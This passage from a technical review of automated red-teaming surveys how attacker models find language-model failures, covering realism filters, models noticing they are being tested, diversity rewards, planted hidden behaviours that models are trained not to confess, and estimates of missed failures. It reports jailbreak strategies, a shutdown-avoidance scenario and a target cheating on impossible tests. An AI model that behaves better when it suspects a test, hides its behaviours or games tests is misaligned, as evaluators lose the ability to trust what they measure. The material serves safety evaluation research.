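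Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the attacker's turns before the target sees it. If a turn looks too implausible, the attacker has to rewrite it. The check is a threshold, so a turn that passes gets no extra credit for being more realistic.

The filter also differs from a fluency penalty in its aim, which is to make the target less likely to recognize a test. Many models can now tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in use. Anthropic separates two sources of suspicion. Some cues come from the surroundings, such as contradictory tool outputs or an obviously planted temptation. Others come from the task, such as giving the target unusual authority or conflicting goals. The filter is supposed to remove only the first kind, because the second often triggers the behaviour under test. Anthropic concedes that the line is not always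 clear and that the filter sometimes blocks too much or too little.

With the filter alone, Claude models said they were being tested less often, by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenarios by hand reduced the rate by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%. These figures count only suspicion that the target stated.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly the same for most of the ten targets, except that several became less likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the more realistic versions introduced the opportunity for misbehaviour later and surrounded it with mundane material, so some targets never noticed it. A developer who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better behaviour.

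*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures one chosen behaviour across many generated scenarios. A judge scores each finished conversation for that behaviour and, separately, for qualities such as unrealism. The unrealism score doesn't affect the search. As with a Pareto front, users can decide afterwards how much weight to give it, for example by filtering out unrealistic conversations, but the tool may already have used queries on conversations that nobody wants.

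Gupta and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself when it was supposed to judge neutrally. They took 150 conversations and dropped those that scored 7 or more out of 10 for unrealism, for being an invalid test, or for the target's awareness of being tested. The rate of self-favouring was slightly higher among the rest. Success and realism usually conflict in this field, but here they increased together, as one would expect if a suspicious target behaves well. The test covers one behaviour in one model, and it filtered on three qualities at once.

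### Searching for kinds of question

Adding up the probability of all messages that share a flaw avoids the problem with long and specific requests. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* by searching for categories of ordinary queries. Each category is a short description, such as "a query in Chinese that asks about family roles", that covers many individual messages.

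Rahn and colleagues trained two models on public records of what people ask chatbots, such as the WildChat collection. One model proposes categories of queries, and the other writes queries that fit them. The target answers the queries, and a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". The category's score combines the scores of its queries. A filter also penalises queries that explicitly ask for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find failures that would surprise an innocent user.

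One version of the search used reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories but left the query writer unchanged. The attacker therefore couldn't raise its score by refining the wording of a single message, which may be how the grout question arose. In the other version, a language model looked at the worst queries so far, described what they had in common, and tested new queries from that category and neighbouring ones.

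Rahn and colleagues tried this on seven models with 12 principles. One model, asked to predict the future of technology, replied that AI would rule humanity. This was far more likely when the query was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Another model offered sexist titles when asked for funny names for university courses. In every setting, both forms of search found categories that drew worse responses than those found by a baseline with the same number of queries, which picked categories at random from natural traffic. This is good evidence that directing the search helps, but not that scoring categories works better than scoring single prompts, because the baseline scored categories too.

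Averaging also gives some protection against the judge's errors. A single false alarm on an ordinary message can rank first in a search over individual prompts, but it barely changes the average for a whole category. An error that affects every query in the category would still distort the average.

The score leaves out how common a category is. Suppose one message in a million belongs to category A, and 60% of those messages draw a bad answer, while one message in a hundred belongs to category B, and 1% of those draw one. The search scores A sixty times higher, yet B produces about 170 times as many bad answers in use. The filter also discourages open requests for bad behaviour, so the method will miss most failures that involve deliberate misuse, however many people attempt it.

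### Plausible, likely or believed

A message can be realistic in that a judge finds it plausible, that people actually send it, or that the target takes it for the real thing rather than a test. A message can have one of these properties without the others, so a search that selects for one can lose failures that selecting for another would have kept.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures plausibility by showing a judge one Petri transcript and one real transcript and asking it to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the wrong transcript, so 50% would mean it did no better than chance. The paper also checks the judge on pairs of real transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to label as tests the transcripts in which a user had asked for something harmful, and it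 was most likely to judge routine coding sessions real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

A filter or reward based on such a judge would steer the search away from harmful and peculiar requests that people do make. In the shop's case, it might discard a real customer's threat against a courier and keep a tidy three-paragraph complaint. The search would then miss failures that angry, confused or malicious users run into.

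The verdict also depends on how much the judge reads. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* (2026) gave Petri's attacker a tool that imitates real users' writing. The win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but whole conversations became no more convincing. The judge still flagged the harmful subject and a story that unfolded too neatly. Generators trained on chatbot messages were worse at imitating requests to a coding assistant, so a model of realistic input from one product may not suit another.

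The order in which transcripts are presented also affects realism judgments. *Measuring eval awareness* found that Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to accept a test transcript as real when it came second in the pair, and Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely. Balancing the order would keep comparisons between methods fair, but a realism score from a single reading could easily put an attack on the wrong side of a threshold.

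Selecting for situations that are likely in use hides failures that occur in unlikely ones. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Using real code and tools left the win rate near zero, rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The scenario itself kept the win rate low, since very few deployed models are told that they will be shut down. A search that weighted failures by frequency would drop this scenario and most attacks by skilled criminals, though a developer might care a great deal about both.

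Whether the target treats the situation as real matters only if it changes what the target does. In another set of experiments, Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug when one of the software's tests was impossible to pass, and told it not to edit the tests. Giving the attacker real system prompts, tools and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target cheated about as often as before. Perhaps suspicion that it was being tested had never affected its behaviour. Or perhaps 32.8% is still too low to make a difference, since a model might change its behaviour only once it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, in which case every version of the experiment would miss the same failures.

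A test can become less accurate if it never makes the model suspect that it is being tested. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real people had sent to chatbots, the models said in about 1% of cases that they might be in a test. These models are therefore sometimes suspicious in real use, and an attacker that always avoided raising suspicion would find failures that real users with the same aims would not get.

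## Can diversity be treated as one more score?

A novelty score turns diversity into one more number, but it measures only how much an attack adds to the set found so far, not how diverse the set is. The score therefore depends on the order in which the search finds attacks. Suppose the shop's search finds the request for a refund on somebody else's gift on Monday and the similar request for a refund on one shoe on Tuesday. The gift request gets a high novelty score and the shoe request a low one. If the search had found them in the opposite order, the scores would have been reversed.

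Novelty scores therefore go out of date. An attack that passes a novelty threshold today might fail it next week, after the search has found others like it. A novelty threshold also tends to keep the first example of a flaw instead of the worst. If a gift-card question draws a vague hint about a refund, the search will later reject a rewording that draws a firm promise of £1,000, because the two questions are too similar.

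In GRPO training, a score that is the same for every attempt in a group has no effect, so a bonus for the diversity of the whole group would do nothing. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points this out and gives each attempt its own share of the bonus. In the simplest case, an attempt earns −log p, where p is the share of the group that uses the same strategy. If six of eight attempts use role-play and two use technical jargon, each role-play attempt earns −log 0.75, or 0.29, and each jargon attempt earns 1.39. The average over the group is 0.56, which is the entropy of its mix of strategies, a standard measure of variety.

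### Why average distance fades as a signal

As with the curiosity-driven attacker, novelty measured as average distance from all earlier attacks hardly falls when an attack is repeated, because the thousandth attack moves the average by only about a thousandth. An average also barely separates a rare kind of attack from a new one. Suppose the history holds 900 role-plays, 90 refund requests and 10 gift-card questions, with a distance of 0 between attacks of the same kind and 1 between attacks of different kinds. Another gift-card question has an average distance of 0.99 from the history, and an entirely new kind of attack has 1.00. Nearest-neighbour distance compares an attack only with the most similar earlier one, so however long the history is, the gift-card question scores 0 and the new kind of attack scores 1.

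Many methods average over several nearest neighbours. With 16, the next gift-card question would score 6/16, or 0.375, because ten of its neighbours are identical to it. After six more, the score would be zero. The number of neighbours sets how many examples of one flaw the attacker is rewarded for. Part of DiveR-CT's extra variety came from switching from the whole history to 16 neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't steer the attacker towards rarer kinds of attack, because it gives the same score of zero to a kind with 20 earlier examples and to one with 900. It also works only as well as the measure of distance it uses.

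### What counts as a different attack

Ding and colleagues measured diversity in words, in sentence meaning and in topic. They count "make something explosive" and "assemble a detonator" as the same topic, although the two have no words in common. To measure topic diversity, they took embeddings (numerical representations) of each prompt and its reply from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that sorts harmful content by type, and compared each pair with its nearest neighbours.

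The table shows their results for three attackers against GPT-4o, where 0 would mean that all the attacks were identical. CALM is an attacker rewarded for using unfamiliar words.

| Attacker | Word diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on success alone | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| CALM | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| RedTopic | 21.9 | 13.9 |

CALM nearly matched RedTopic on word diversity, but its attacks repeatedly involved assassins. Its topic diversity score was even lower than that of the attacker trained only for success, which mostly wrote about hackers. RedTopic's lead in topic diversity is partly a result of its training, since its reward included that measure.

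To check that measure, Ding and colleagues applied it to existing jailbreak prompts. Sets with one template and many topics should score higher than sets with many templates and one topic, and they did, at 10.9 to 15.2 compared with 2.6 to 5.3. The check failed with embeddings from another safety classifier, DuoGuard, because a set of prompts all about economic harm scored 16.6, higher than any of the sets with one template and many topics.

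Sentence embeddings can also give conflicting results. In the same check, they changed more when the template changed than when the topic did. Song and colleagues found the reverse with their own prompts. Pairs of attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. Plausibly, the embedding mostly reflects whatever takes up more of the text, which is the template in an elaborate jailbreak and the goal in a shorter request. Because the goal had the larger effect on their prompts, Song and colleagues removed the information that identifies it before measuring distance, much as Beutel and colleagues did for their style factor.

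*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a GFlowNet attacker that scored fairly well on embedding distance even though it repeatedly asked how to find somebody's home address. The paper instead labels each attack with one of a safety classifier's harm categories. Two attacks have a distance of 1 if their categories differ and 0 if they match, so the average distance is the chance that two randomly drawn attacks belong to different categories. This measure exposes the repetition, but it does not distinguish between privacy attacks.

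### Keeping the best attack of each kind

An archive sorts attacks into categories instead of measuring the distance between them. The engineer defines the categories, called cells, for example by type of harm and style of attack, and the search keeps the best attack in each cell. Rainbow Teaming brought this idea to language models in 2024, using an evolutionary search that alters stored prompts and keeps the improvements.

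Attacks in an archive compete only within their cell. In the Pareto example, a message that revealed a customer's address lost its place to a refund request that scored 0.01 higher on both success and realism. An archive with separate cells for privacy and refunds would keep both. It would also replace the vague hint about a refund with the firm promise of £1,000, because each cell keeps its best attack rather than its first.

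Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), used 14 types of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. They told the attacker which cell to aim for and rewarded it with

toxicity × probability of the right harm × probability of the right style

so a toxic reply in the wrong cell earned little. Diversity enters this method twice, as factors in the reward and as the structure of the archive from which the attackers learn. Four attackers divided the styles among themselves.

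The table compares QDRT with other methods against Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier successes to Rainbow Teaming. The last column is the total toxicity divided by the approximate number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled | Total toxicity of the best attacks | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
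| Reinforcement learning without a diversity term | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT's advantage over the other trained attackers comes entirely from filling more cells, since its average per cell is no higher. But coverage can overstate an attacker's success, because a cell counts as filled even if its best attack hardly ever works. Against Gemma 2 9B, the prompts that Wang and colleagues started from filled 12% of the cells with an average toxicity of only about 0.12.

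The comparison also favours QDRT because the GFlowNet and the ordinary reinforcement learning attacker were not rewarded for filling these cells. Some of QDRT's advantage could have come from quirks of the judge that labelled the styles, so Wang and colleagues relabelled the attacks with a different model. QDRT still led the GFlowNet, 96.2 to 71.7.

A kind of failure that nobody listed has no cell of its own. The search puts every attack in its most probable cell, so an unlisted flaw competes with unrelated ones for the same place. The 14 types of harm include defamation and election misinformation, but none covers promising refunds against a shop's policy. If the classifier filed all such promises under "specialized advice", which includes financial advice, the archive would keep at most one for each style of attack.

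Finer cells reduce this problem but are harder to fill. Song and colleagues used a list of 397 attack techniques to evaluate their attacker, and combining it with the 14 types of harm would give 5,558 cells. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles would change the scores, and leave a systematic test to future work. Every cell in an archive also counts equally, even if one flaw affects thousands of customers and another affects none.

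### How training on success narrows the attacks

In November 2026, Tava published two studies of attackers with no diversity reward, which show what such a reward has to counteract. In one study, Tava trained three attackers while also retraining their targets. After 24 updates, the attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, measured as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal. The share of successful attacks that used a hypothetical or fictional framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

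Diversity at first rose for two of the three attackers, to 141% and 166% of its original level, so an early check would have been reassuring. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. A rougher comparison, between attacks of similar length, put the final figures at about 70% of the original level.

In the other study, Tava reexamined the 72 updates from those three runs to find when narrowing begins. In every update, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. Selecting by success therefore narrows the set even before the attacker has learned anything.

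In two of three new runs, the attacker largely abandoned methods that would still have found failures. By the end, at least 80% of its attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings still worked about half the time. The common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often, so if success had a weight of 1 in a sum, the alternatives would need a diversity bonus at least 0.05 to 0.16 larger to score as well. This is a rough guide, because each new run used a different set-up and the same judge scored them all.

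A measure based on wording did not show the decline. The attacks on one goal shared few three-word sequences from the start, so the measure started near its maximum and stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. Over the same period, embedding distance fell by nearly half in two of the runs.

### Adding diversity without rewarding failure

In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) first trained the attacker on novelty alone and paraphrased its best prompts. They then combined diversity with toxicity differently at each of three steps. They trained the attacker further on a weighted sum of toxicity and novelty, and chose the version with the highest harmonic mean of toxicity and diversity. When using the finished attacker, they generated several candidates and took the most toxic one that met a minimum novelty.

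Against Llama 3.2 1B, ToxiPrompt's harmonic mean of toxicity and diversity was 0.779, compared with 0.680 for CALM, the best of the other methods. Most of this lead came from diversity, which was calculated as one minus the overlap in wording. ToxiPrompt scored 0.970 on diversity and CALM 0.768, while their toxicity scores were closer, at 0.651 and 0.610. With CALM's diversity, ToxiPrompt would have had a harmonic mean of about 0.70.

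Low overlap in wording is weak evidence that ToxiPrompt finds more kinds of failure, because paraphrasing reduces overlap without exposing a new flaw. CALM also scored well on variety of wording in the RedTopic comparison, despite its repeated use of assassins. In Lee and Lee's human ratings, ToxiPrompt's replies scored much higher on harmfulness (0.850 against 0.517), but the ratings covered only 20 replies per method and didn't measure variety.

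CoFiBreak, from October 2026, rewards diversity only in attacks that work well enough. Each attack is a conversation of several messages. The attacker always earns a reward for effectiveness. Once that reward passes a threshold, the attacker also earns weighted bonuses if the attack uses a rare strategy, differs from its nearest neighbour in the group, or differs from its nearest neighbours in earlier training. This prevents the problem in the refund example, where a harmless new request scored higher than a role-play that still sometimes worked.

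Song and colleagues tested the threshold by setting it to zero. On 30 goals, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but the success rate on the first try fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. Since no other settings changed, this is good evidence that the threshold matters, though the test was small. It doesn't show whether multiplying the bonuses by success would have worked as well.

The threshold didn't remove the trade-off, because the bonuses still compete with effectiveness above it. With five tries per goal, the attacker met every goal with low diversity weights, 93.3% with the chosen weights, and 73.3% with weights about twice as high.

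The fairest comparison for CoFiBreak is with SEMA, which uses the same effectiveness reward without the diversity terms. Both attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B, and Song and colleagues then tested them on Claude Opus 4.6. With ten tries at each HarmBench goal, CoFiBreak met 52.8% of the goals and SEMA 24.5%. SEMA did better against GPT-5 mini on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%.

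CoFiBreak also found more kinds of attack. In equal numbers of successful attacks on three newer models, it used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of the 397 techniques as SEMA did. The most common technique in successful attacks was a fictional setting on GPT-5 mini and a request for step-by-step instructions on Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that had settled on fiction would therefore have represented Claude's weaknesses poorly.

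### Retraining the target instead of scoring diversity

Active Attacks builds diversity into the search without a novelty term. Yun and colleagues trained an attacker for a while, stored the prompts that worked, and trained the target to refuse them. They then reset the attacker to its original state and repeated the process, for five rounds by default. The attacker gets no reward for repeating an old attack because it no longer works. At the end, they trained a final attacker on the prompts from every round.

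The paper compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet by training one copy of the target to refuse each method's prompts, then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, and the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks' prompts. The paper calls this a more than 400-fold improvement, but the two figures come from differently trained targets, so they don't measure how much more often Active Attacks would succeed on the same one. They do show that Active Attacks' prompts covered nearly everything the GFlowNet had found, while the GFlowNet's prompts missed much of what Active Attacks had found. Both methods used the same number of queries, and retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time.

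Tava's second study seems to conflict with this. One attacker faced a fixed target, and another faced a target that learned to refuse its successful attacks. After 12 updates, the attacker with the fixed target retained 50% of its original diversity and the other retained 89%. After 24, the figures were 52% and 55%. Retraining the target delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

Three differences between the methods could explain this. Tava kept training the same attacker, so its learned tendencies carried into each new round, while Yun and colleagues reset theirs and pooled the results. Tava also trained its target for only about 12 small steps at a time. Finally, Tava measured variety among attacks on a single goal, whereas Yun and colleagues mainly looked for different types of harm.

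Retraining can also change which flaws the target has. Some attacks from later rounds may exploit weaknesses that the retraining introduced, though a red team could identify these by trying the attacks on the original target. It is harder to notice when retraining removes a flaw before the search finds it. If the shop's chatbot learns to refuse refunds on other people's gifts, it may also start refusing refunds on single shoes before the search has tried one. The shop would then never learn that the chatbot its customers are using has that flaw.

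## How can we tell which failures a search missed?

A search's own statistics cover only the attacks it tried and scored, so they can all look excellent even if a fluency filter kept the search from finding any of the failures that unpunctuated messages cause.

Many failures can remain even after new finds slow down. *STADS* (2018) compares software testing to counting species, and examines fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. Discoveries sometimes seemed to level off, then jumped when the fuzzer happened on a special value that let it reach a new part of the program. Similarly, an attacker that has run out of new role-plays could seem to have found everything, then find more failures when it first tries writing in Finnish.

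### Planting known failures

Engineers can see which failures a search misses if they hide the failures in the target themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include agreeing with users who are wrong and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

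An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that starts the target's replies for it | 51.6% |
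| Chat and a tool that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

The results behind these averages differ widely between behaviours. With Petri's conversations, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found the hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. The investigator rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers using chat alone. It found this in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when the target was made to write the user's messages, because the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

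These tools differ in far more than how they combine objectives, but one of them, Petri, does use a combining rule. It ran 106 scenarios on each model and kept the 50 conversations with the highest sum of two scores, one for how concerning the conversation was and one for how bizarre. This rule could drop a conversation in which the model did something concerning that looked ordinary. Ranking the same conversations by the product of the two scores, or by concern alone, would show which planted behaviours each rule keeps, without any new queries to the target. A fuller test would train one attacker several times against the models with planted behaviours, changing only the combining rule.

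The planted failures should differ in ways that affect which rules find them. The shop could train one copy of its chatbot to promise refunds only when a message contains an order number and two dates, and another to do so only when a message has no punctuation. Multiplying by the likelihood of the whole text should make the first flaw hard to find, and a fluency filter should hide the second.

Engineers also need to check that the planted failure is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. If a search finds nothing in one of the other six, the search method may not be the reason.

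A poor result can also come from a poor implementation. One of the original AuditBench tools altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, and found 35% to 39% of the behaviours in two groups of models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% for a later version of the same idea. A badly tuned product rule could likewise lose to a well-tuned sum mainly because of the tuning.

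Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave traces in the model. Success also depended heavily on the training method. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. And engineers can only plant failures they have thought of.

Even so, planted failures help us roughly estimate how strongly an empty result suggests that a flaw is absent. Suppose a search reports a flaw in 15 of 16 runs on models that have it, and in 1 of 16 runs on clean models. If it then finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model has the flaw fall by a factor of 15. If the search had detected the planted flaw in only 5 of 16 runs, the odds would fall by only about a quarter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a method provides no evidence either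 way if it "succeeds" equally often against safe and unsafe models, however high its success rate.

### Pooling searches that differ only in the rule

A developer can also compare rules on the real target, where nobody knows the full list of failures, by changing only the combining rule and keeping the attacker, judge and number of queries the same. Each rule needs at least two runs, because even two runs of the same search will find somewhat different failures. If two runs under the sum share 40 failures, but a run under the sum and a similar-sized run under the product share only 15, the change of rule probably caused much of the difference.

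The overlap also gives an estimate of how many failures both searches missed. Suppose the sum finds 60 distinct failures and the product finds 50, with 15 in common, so that together they have found 95. The product found a quarter of the failures that the sum had found. If it also found a quarter of all the failures that exist, the total is

60 × 50 / 15 = 200

and about 105 are still missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. The paper uses a variant known as the Chapman estimate, which gives 61 × 51 / 16 − 1, or about 193, in this example.

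The estimate is too low when both searches favour the same easy failures. Suppose the target actually has 350 failures.

| | Failures that exist | Found by the sum | Found by the product | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Hard to find | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 350 | 60 | 50 | 15 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 200, but the searches have missed 255 failures instead of 105. The easy failures make up most of the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. Applying the formula to each row separately would give the right answers, 50 and 300, but the engineer would have to know which failures were hard to find. The second figure would also be based on only three shared failures. A failure that neither search could find doesn't affect the estimate. If both searches use a filter that rejects Finnish,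 the estimate leaves out every failure that only Finnish messages cause.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an earlier attempt to count the links in a citation graph by searching once for labels and once for names. An author who cites something by label doesn't need to cite it by name too, so the two lists had little overlap and the estimate was inflated. Using one search that puts success strictly first and another that puts realism strictly first would probably inflate the estimate in the same way, since the first favours gibberish and the second favours everyday questions. If they found 60 and 50 failures with only one in common, the formula would give 3,000.

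These errors can't be detected from the result alone. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture by estimating how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from several incomplete logs, in a setting where the true count was known. The 95% intervals should have contained the true count 95% of the time. When two logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third couldn't see, the intervals contained it only 19% of the time, though they were hardly any wider than before.

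The intervals were also less reliable when records were matched without exact identifiers. In one environment, they contained the true count 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. Attacks also lack identifiers, so two that expose the same flaw can be counted as different failures. If the refund on another person's gift and the refund on one shoe expose the same flaw, counting them separately lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

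Adding a different kind of source helped most. In a live test, two logs that tended to lose records at the same moments gave intervals that contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems.) In red teaming, human testers or customer complaints could be the different source, since they are less likely than a second automated attacker to share the first one's blind spots.

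### Rescoring with a judge the search never used

All of these counts depend on the failures being real. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts causes a real failure, and the judge catches every one but also wrongly flags 1% of the other attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it flags 100 real failures and 999 harmless attempts, so only about 9% of the flagged attempts are real failures.

Training can make this worse. Suppose the attacker finds a kind of muddled question that the judge always wrongly flags as a successful attack, and uses it for a tenth of its attempts. The measured success rate rises from 1.1% to 11%, while the share of flagged attacks that actually succeeded falls below 1%.

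A second judge can remove many of the false alarms if the search has never used it, even to choose between versions of the attacker. If it has the same error rates as the first judge but makes its mistakes independently, it will wrongly flag only about 10 of the 999 harmless replies that the first judge flagged, and 91% of the attacks that both judges flag will be real. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, only 17% will be real. Zhao and colleagues used a second classifier this way, and DiveR-CT's results held up better than those of the attacker trained on success alone. Lee and colleagues tried the attacks on other models, which shows whether those models share a flaw but not whether the flaw is real, since a real flaw may exist in only one model.

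Judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. Judges can therefore agree and all be wrong, so people still need to read a sample of the flagged attacks.

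In one comparison from the same study, correcting for the judge's false alarms changed how the attacks ranked. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to a request and tries it up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. It had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

To find real failures that the first judge didn't flag, somebody has to read a random sample of the unflagged attempts, because rescoring covers only the flagged ones. If people read 1,000 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged attempts and find no failures, the failure rate among them is probably below 0.3%, but there could still be about 300 failures.

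### Keeping discovery apart from frequency

A success rate doesn't measure how many distinct failures a search found or how often they occur in use, and it may not be a fair way to compare two searches. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires both rates to estimate the same thing, with the same mix of goals, number of tries and definition of success. The judge must also measure success accurately for both searches.

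They showed how much the number of tries can matter by sending Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no attack added. They counted a goal as met if any of 50 replies was harmful, and the success rate was 83%. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The choice of goals can be just as misleading. Of that study's ten requests about political activities, they found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

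For rules that combine objectives, the second condition is probably the harder one to meet, because a sum that allows gibberish and a product that rules it out will elicit different kinds of replies. So engineers should measure the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately for each rule.

Importance sampling can sometimes turn the results of a search into a rate for ordinary use. Suppose the shop's attacker makes half its attempts with the shopkeeper role-play, which works 90% of the time, and 1% with the odd gift request, which works 60% of the time. Its other attempts never work. Among customers, one message in a million is the role-play and one in a thousand is the gift request. In 1,000 attempts, the attacker will have about 450 successes with the role-play and 6 with the gift request. Weighting each success by its probability among customers divided by its probability under the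 attacker gives

(450 × 0.000001/0.5 + 6 × 0.001/0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0006

This is the correct rate, about six failures per 10,000 messages. But nearly all of it comes from the six successful gift requests, so if the search had happened to find only three, the estimate would have been half as large. If the attacker had stopped proposing gift requests, the estimate would have been more than 600 times too low, and we could not have detected the error from the remaining 450 successes.

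The rule for combining objectives helps determine which messages the attacker proposes. A strict filter gives every message it rejects a probability of zero, so reweighting the sample cannot recover those messages. One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the attempts from real customer messages. Every message that customers send then has at least a tenth of its natural probability, so no weight can exceed 10. The sample may still miss rare failures.

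Reweighting works better when both probabilities are known. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reweights the target's replies instead of the attacker's inputs. As with the propensity bound, it samples replies from a less safe copy of the target, then corrects for how likely the original was to give each one. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights.

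It also gives a rate only for one exact prompt, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised one model's chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A search that tries each input only once will also miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it replied 10,000 times to each.

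Another approach is to track probability during the search. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* starts with random prompts, keeps those that draw the most severe replies, generates similar prompts whose replies are at least as severe, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts left after three rounds pass the final threshold, the probability that a random prompt passes it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. This is a threshold rule that records what share of prompts it excludes. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so the result doesn't show how often users will see the behaviour.

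Kaur calculates how little a clean test shows when failures are rare. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only 23%. When the alternatives are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 harmless replies are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues get more information from a small sample because they use each query's probability of drawing a harmful reply, even if it hasn't drawn one yet. They extend a power law fitted to the logarithms of the ten highest probabilities. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the power law it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7%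 for the worst in 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, so attacks chosen for their high scores can't be used to forecast the results of customers' messages.

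Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two attackers should get the remaining budget, one that could send many queries on that budget or one that could send few. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.
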